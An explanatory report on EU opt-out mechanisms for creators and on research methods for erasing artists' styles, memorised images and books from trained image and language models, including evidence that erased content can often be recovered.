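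According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which took effect in August 2025, promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. They also promise to respect other machine-readable signals that standards bodies adopt or that an EU process agrees on. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with the underlying legal duty by all providers, including those that have not signed, and has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

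Companies must also publish a summary of their training data, including a list of the 10 per cent of web domains from which they collected the most material. An illustrator's own website is unlikely to be among them. The Commission recommends that companies answer rights holders' questions about particular domains, but does not require it.

A robots.txt file applies to a website, not to a work, so an illustrator can edit the one on her own site but not those on the shops, fan forums and social networks where her pictures also appear. The alternative is to put the reservation of rights in data inside the image file. The Disruptive Competition Project, in *Copyright & AI*, objects that websites routinely strip such data when they compress images, and that anyone can alter it. The group argues for the technology industry, which would rather rely on robots.txt, but stripping is a serious problem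 for any creator whose pictures other people repost.

It also reports that stakeholders disagreed about the options at a Commission workshop in June 2026, and that the Commission then delayed the next workshop. IPTC, in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, recommends thirteen techniques to publishers. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, conclude that creators still have no reliable way to get an opt-out to the companies that must respect it.

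One proposed solution is a European registry of opt-outs. Creators would register a fingerprint calculated from the work's content, so that developers could recognise the work in a renamed file, a different format or a nearly identical copy. *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, from Out-Law News, reports that researchers working for the European Commission found such a registry could be useful. It would help with reposted pictures, but probably not with translations, retellings or fans' imitations. The British government shelved its own opt-out plan after respondents to a consultation objected, among other things, that individual creators could not manage opt-outs across many platforms and copies.

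It is also unclear how far Article 4 covers AI training. The EU's highest court could settle this in the Hungarian case about Google's chatbot. In November 2026, however, the court's adviser called the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). If the judges agree, they may leave the matter open.

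The developers of Apertus voluntarily looked for websites that block well-known AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from web collections going back to 2013 (*Apertus*, 2025). A block ordinarily stops only new visits, so applying it to old collections protects creators much more. This approach is harder to apply to images. For one image dataset, Xu and colleagues calculated that keeping only images from sites known to permit crawling would discard about 96 per cent of it, while dropping only images from sites known to object would discard about 2 per cent. Almost all of the images came from sites whose owners had expressed no clear preference, so the result depends on whether a developer treats the lack of a preference as permission.

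Respecting opt-outs has not reduced language models' performance much so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that models trained only on pages that robots.txt files allow can still perform well, but the researchers tested only models small enough to train on a university budget and warn that the loss may grow as more sites opt out.

The main limit on an opt-out is that it may come after a model has already been trained on the work. The Commission's account of developers' duties covers the collection and use of training data, but includes no duty to remove a work from a finished model. A new release may not remove the work either, because developers often build new releases from the old weights. Apertus 1.5, for example, continues the training of version 1.0, so it may retain what the earlier model learned from a website before its owner opted out.

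## Erasing works and styles from a trained model

A developer who receives a creator's request after training can edit the finished model, which costs far less than training a new one. Some methods change the model's weights, while others intervene only while the model is generating a picture. In either case, the edit may remove the creator's work from the model or only make it harder to retrieve.

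### Training an image model away from a name

Concept erasure changes an image model so that a chosen name in a prompt no longer produces the style, person or object it refers to. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the artist's name and no pictures:

1. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and edits the other.
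2. The edited copy starts a picture from a prompt with the artist's name and stops partway, while the picture still contains noise.
3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice, with the name and with no prompt. The difference between the predictions is what the name contributes.
4. The software reverses that difference and trains the edited copy to predict the result whenever the prompt contains the name.

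The target for the edited copy is

ε(no prompt) − η × [ε(name) − ε(no prompt)],

where each ε is a prediction by the frozen copy and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". At η = 1, the edited copy learns to predict −0.1 for "Van Gogh", which is as far below 0.2 as the old prediction was above it.

Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the reversal. At the common guidance scale of 7.5, the original model would use 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The edited model would use 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, if its prediction with no prompt has not changed. The name now steers the picture away from Van Gogh about as strongly as it used to steer it towards him.

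The target has no term that protects other styles, so the effect on them depends heavily on which weights are edited. Cross-attention is the part of the network through which the prompt influences the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues edited only the cross-attention weights, Van Gogh's style disappeared mainly from pictures whose prompts named him. When they edited the other weights, traces of his style also disappeared from pictures in many other artists' styles. They recommend the cross-attention version for artists, but it works largely by breaking the link between the name and the style, so the rest of the network can probably still produce swirling brushstrokes.

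*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests its erasure method on four contemporary artists, including the illustrator Kelly McKernan, and on the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen people saw five real works by an artist beside one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made that picture.

| Further picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
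| Stable Diffusion, prompted with the artist's name | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion, told to avoid the artist's name | 2.22 |
| Stable Diffusion after ESD | 1.12 |

The erasure clearly worked for these prompts. But 1.12 is close to the lowest possible rating and far below the rating for similar human artists. A model trained without McKernan's work would probably come closer to her style by chance, so ESD seems to steer pictures away from the style instead of making the model behave as if it had been trained without her work.

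### Editing the weights in one calculation

Cross-attention converts each part of the prompt with a matrix of weights, W. A faster family of methods calculates a new matrix directly, without any training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the best-known example, looks for the matrix V that minimises

Σ ‖Vc − Wc*‖² over the names to erase + Σ ‖Vc − Wc‖² over the names to keep.

Here c is the embedding of a name, and c* is the embedding of a harmless substitute such as "art". The first sum makes the model treat "Van Gogh" as if the prompt said "art". The second keeps the model's treatment of the names it lists the same, but names on neither list get no protection. The minimum has an exact solution, which a computer can find in one step.

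*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared how well ESD and UCE erase classes of objects. UCE erased them more thoroughly but did more damage to other objects. ESD preserved other objects well, but the model sometimes still drew the erased one, such as a church. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) extended the direct calculation to FLUX and tested it on the styles of five artists, including Rembrandt and Andy Warhol.

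### What happens to neighbouring artists

Erasing one artist's style usually weakens other artists' styles too. *GRACE* (2026) used ESD to erase Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the CLIP score, the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its prompt, here multiplied by 100.

| Prompts for | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 28.38 | 21.88 | −6.50 |
| Monet | 28.52 | 25.54 | −2.98 |
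| Picasso | 28.79 | 26.16 | −2.63 |
| Rembrandt | 28.75 | 26.72 | −2.03 |
| Ordinary subjects | 26.73 | 26.43 | −0.30 |

Monet's score fell nearly half as much as Van Gogh's, although Monet was not the target of the erasure. A test on ordinary subjects alone would have missed almost all of this damage. *ForceForget* (2026) likewise found that ESD and three other methods strongly affected Picasso's style when used to erase Van Gogh's. Artists who worked in the same tradition as the erased artist are probably at greater risk, because their styles overlap more.

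A higher erasure strength, η, removes more of the unwanted content but does more damage to other pictures. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity from the model at η = 1, they removed 83 per cent of cases, and the accuracy of pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7 per cent. At η = 10, they removed 92 per cent, and accuracy fell by 34 per cent.

A developer would also have to handle many requests. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark for erasing styles, tests erasing one target after another, as well as prompts designed to bring a style back. *HyperErase* (2026) trained a network to produce the weight changes for any requested concept. Simply combining the changes for many concepts made the erasure much weaker, but correcting the size of each change brought it back close to the level of a separate ESD edit. The method also worked on FLUX, though less well, in a test that used nudity rather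 than styles.

### Whether an erased style comes back

Researchers typically test style erasure by generating pictures from prompts that name the artist and counting how often an image classifier still recognises the style. The result depends on how many guesses the classifier gets. *ActErase* (2026) used 50 prompts per artist and reported how often the erased artist was the classifier's first guess, or among its first three or five. After an earlier method, Concept-prune, was used to erase Picasso's style, he was never the first guess, but he was among the first three for 34 per cent of the pictures and among the first five for 48 per cent.

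*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses GPT-5 as the classifier and measures how far the generated pictures are from the artist's real works. It scores both the erased artist and artists the edit should not affect. Its main test cases are Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan. The McKernan results are more useful for living illustrators, since most studies concentrate on a few famous dead painters.

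Prompts that name the artist are the easiest test for an erasure method to pass, because the edit was trained on the name. On ordinary prompts, *VisualErase* (2026) reduced the share of pictures recognised as Van Gogh's from 76 per cent to zero. Under a harder test, called TINA+, Van Gogh's palette and brushwork became recognisable again with two older methods, ESD and the later STEREO, while *VisualErase* still produced coherent pictures without the style. That is the best recent result for style, but the researchers chose the test themselves, and a method that resists one search can still fail against another.

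Erasure can also fail when the user supplies a picture. *ForceForget* found that when the starting image contained nudity, most methods removed less than 30 per cent of it, compared with 96.4 per cent for its own method. None of these studies included the same test with an illustrator's drawing, but an edit that breaks the link between an artist's name and a style would probably have little effect when the uploaded picture already shows that style.

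Newer kinds of image model need their own erasure methods. Some generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. *Obliviate* (2026) erased Van Gogh's style from several of these and measured the result on 500 prompts. It reports that after erasure with other methods, Van Gogh's swirling skies remained visible in two of the models.

### Blocking a memorised picture during generation

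When a model reproduces a particular painting rather than an artist's style, erasing everything associated with the artist's name would be excessive and might not stop the copying. Several methods instead detect or weaken the process that leads to a copy while the model is generating, without changing its weights.

Interventions during image generation have to act early. *Steering Away from Memorization* (Karnik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which the prompt influenced only the first two of 50 denoising steps and the model still produced the memorised picture.

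The simplest method extends the test in which Kim and No replaced the repeated end markers in short prompts with exclamation marks. When they also blanked out the one remaining end marker, the average SSCD score fell from 0.14 to 0.08. These scores measure similarity to the model's own earlier output, not to the training image, so they can't be compared directly with other studies' scores. The change applies to every prompt, so nobody has to identify the dangerous ones first. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the CLIP score fell only from 0.35 to 0.34.

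Lian and colleagues work inside cross-attention, which consists of many parallel units called heads. For each head, they compare its attention pattern with the prompt and without it:

score = 1 − cosine similarity of the two patterns.

With a memorised prompt, a few heads in the early layers score unusually high. Damping the three highest-scoring heads in a layer reduced copying substantially, while damping the three lowest-scoring changed almost nothing. The full method removes only the part of the chosen heads' signal that the prompt adds.

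Karnik and colleagues trained a small controller that adjusts the prompt's embedding at each step. The controller learns to keep the picture matched to the prompt while avoiding states in which the prompt has an abnormally strong effect, a typical sign of memorisation. GUARD, a method from Zhao and colleagues, pushes the picture away from what the original prompt would produce and towards what the model predicts when the most heavily weighted parts of the prompt are weakened.

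| Method | Test | SSCD before | SSCD after | CLIP before | CLIP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped heads | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.301 | 0.259 |
| Damped heads | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.295 | 0.273 |
| Trained controller | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.313 | 0.291 |
| Trained controller | SDXL, copying induced by fine-tuning | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.307 | 0.294 |
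| GUARD | Version 1.4, verbatim copies | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.346 | 0.266 |
| GUARD | Version 1.4, template copies | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.219 | 0.186 |
| GUARD | Version 2.0, template copies | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.215 | 0.183 |

The starting scores differ because the studies used different prompts. Zhao and colleagues kept only prompts that scored above 0.7, arguing that weakly memorised prompts make every method look better than it is. They also found that template copies are harder to prevent. On version 1.4, the average score for these copies stayed just above 0.5, the usual cut-off, even with GUARD.

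Every method in the table lowered the CLIP score. Karnik and colleagues point out that part of the fall is harmless, because a copy of the training picture matches its own caption very well. On 1,000 ordinary captions, their score fell only from 0.312 to 0.308. Stronger interventions do real damage, though. When Lian and colleagues damped heads in all 16 layers instead of the first four, SSCD on version 1.4 fell to 0.07, but CLIP fell to 0.174.

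The controller also worked on 3,000 prompts outside its training set, with an average SSCD of about 0.145 against the training images. It needs about 15 hours of training on one graphics card for each new model, and it sometimes changes the subject of an unfamiliar prompt.

Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, criticise changing the prompt at generation because this often weakens the match between picture and prompt. They instead vary the captions during training, describing different objects in the same picture, so their method does not help with a model that has already been trained.

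All these methods suit a hosted service better than a downloadable model, since users who run their own copy can leave the protection out.

### No single place to cut

Developers could give downloaded models lasting protection by finding and deleting the weights that hold a picture. Two earlier methods, NeMo and Wanda, try to do this by setting to zero the weights that respond most strongly to a memorised caption. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this removes the picture.

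They looked beyond written prompts by directly searching the embeddings that the image network receives. They counted a picture as still memorised if at least one of ten outputs had an SSCD score above 0.7 against the training image. The table gives results for verbatim copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Change to the model | Still returned from the original caption | Still returned after the wider search |
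|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | not reported |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| ESD | not reported | 98% |
| Concept Ablation, a similar erasure method | not reported | 97% |
| SISS, which unlearns individual pictures | not reported | 39% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model against many triggers | not reported | 2% |

A search that uses the target picture could in principle supply the picture itself, so a copy might not show that the model had memorised it. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search on pictures the model had not memorised, and it almost never produced a copy. Reproducing an arbitrary picture took about ten times as much searching.

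Further tests show why deletion fails. Searches from 100 random starting points all found embeddings that reproduced the same memorised picture, and these embeddings were widely scattered. The network's activity differed about as much between triggers for the same picture as between triggers for different pictures. The weights that NeMo and Wanda selected also changed from trigger to trigger, and the two methods differed in which layers they identified as important. Deleting 10 per cent of the weights in the layers that Wanda targets, instead of 1 per cent, stopped the copies but badly damaged the model's other pictures.

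This seems to conflict with the title of Lian and colleagues' paper, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, but they tested captions already known to return a copy and chose the heads afresh for each prompt. A few heads can be the main route from a caption to a picture even if the picture isn't stored in them. Blocking that route stops the caption from returning the copy but may leave other routes to it open.

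The last row of the table describes Kowalczuk and colleagues' own method. They repeatedly search for triggers and train the model to produce, for each one, a picture that resembles the original in subject and style but is not a copy. They also train it on ordinary pictures to preserve its other abilities. After five passes, only one picture, which had many duplicates in the training data, could still be recovered. Image quality did not suffer. A version that trained only LoRA adapters failed, which supports their view that the whole model has to change. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the same method left 6 per cent of the memorised pictures recoverable.

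This is the strongest evidence of removal for individual pictures, but the final test used the same kind of search as the training. The developer also has to know which pictures the model has memorised, and nobody has such a list for most models.

### Making a text less likely

For language models, the most direct method reverses ordinary training. Gradient ascent makes the words of the target text less probable, and training on other text at the same time protects the rest of the model's abilities:

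total loss = −(loss on the target text) + λ × (loss on other text).

Minimising this total raises the loss on the target. But that loss has no upper limit, so too much training can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the first term with

(2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the edited and original models give the target text, and β is a setting. With β = 1, the term is 1.39 at the start. Once the text is a hundred times less likely, the term is about 0.02, and there is little left to gain by pushing further. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) notes that both approaches typically make a model worse at other tasks. It found that training a model on text it had written without a prompt reduced verbatim recall and improved its abilities. That method targets no particular work, however, so it cannot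 answer one author's request.

The best-known early test was *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft. They first trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books, to see which words became more likely. They then calculated new scores for every possible next word:

new score = original score − α × max(0, score after extra training − original score).

They trained the original model towards these scores, so that after "Harry" it would write something generic. Like ESD, the method finds the direction in which the books push the model and moves it the opposite way. It took about an hour on one graphics processor and left scores on general tests almost unchanged. By 2024, other researchers had shown that they could still extract knowledge of the books from the model.

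### What the tests on books found

MUSE, a 2024 benchmark, tests unlearning on the Harry Potter books. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) describes the benchmark's measures. To test verbatim memory, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and uses ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the real one. To test knowledge, the tester asks questions and compares the answers with the correct ones. Another measure, privacy leakage, shows whether the model still responds to the forgotten text as it would to text it trained on. This score is zero if the model behaves like one trained without the books.

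*SAUL* (2026) reports results for a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

| Model | Verbatim memory of the books | Knowledge of the books | Privacy leakage | Knowledge to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| After SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | −16.7 | 48.3 |

A model that was not trained on the books still scores 14.3 for verbatim memory, because any sensible continuation shares some words with the original. A score of zero is lower than removing the books would produce, which suggests that the method makes the model avoid reproducing the text. The privacy score is on the same side of zero as before unlearning, so a trace of the training is still detectable. The model also lost more than a quarter of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Two rival methods kept even less, about 39 to 40 points.

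The starting score of 99.8 means that the model could reproduce the books almost word for word. Most released models have memorised most books much less thoroughly, so success on this benchmark is a poor guide to what happens when an obscure novelist asks a company to unlearn a book that its model has barely memorised.

A model can still imitate a work after unlearning stops it from reproducing the text word for word. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) trained English and Dutch models on stories, then applied the unlearning method NPO. Exact matches fell to zero, and the remaining overlap was at the level of a loose paraphrase. Similarity in style and content fell but did not disappear, and the Dutch models kept slightly more of the stories' fictional worlds. The researchers suggest that the models may be generating the stories in a different form rather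 than having unlearned them. They conclude that unlearning reduces the legal risk but does not guarantee compliance.

### Further training and compression

Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which apparently unlearned information resurfaced. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran one of the clearest tests in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The facts were independent of one another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers, yet it recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy. The answers must have stayed in the weights, as the text of *The Handmaid's Tale* did in GPT-4o, which reproduced it after fine-tuning on another author's work.

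Compressing a model can accidentally undo unlearning. Developers often compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that they run on cheaper hardware. Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities tend to change each weight only slightly. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.405, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.4 either way, which erases the edit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models edited with such methods kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After strong compression, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

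This matters most for open-weight models, since users routinely fine-tune and compress them. A company that hosts its model can at least test the exact version it runs.

### How far each method goes

ESD, UCE and their successors suppress a style, most reliably when the user types the artist's name, but they are likely to do some damage to the styles of similar artists. Blocking outputs at generation also suppresses works without removing them from the model, and it is the easiest way for a hosted service to stop known copies. Memorised pictures can still be recovered after pruning, even though pruning changes the weights. For text, gradient ascent and its successors can stop a model from reproducing a book, but the results on MUSE suggest that the text is suppressed rather than removed.

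Fine-tuning the whole model against many triggers comes closest to removal, but only for individual pictures the developer has already identified. *VisualErase* may do the same for styles, and one hard test supports this.

No test can yet prove that an edit has removed a work, since failing to find the work does not rule out memorisation. The best available test is to compare the edited model with one trained without the work, as MUSE does, but even identical scores on every measure would not prove that the two models hold the same information. This comparison does not exist for the largest commercial models, because erasure methods are meant to avoid the expense of training a second model.
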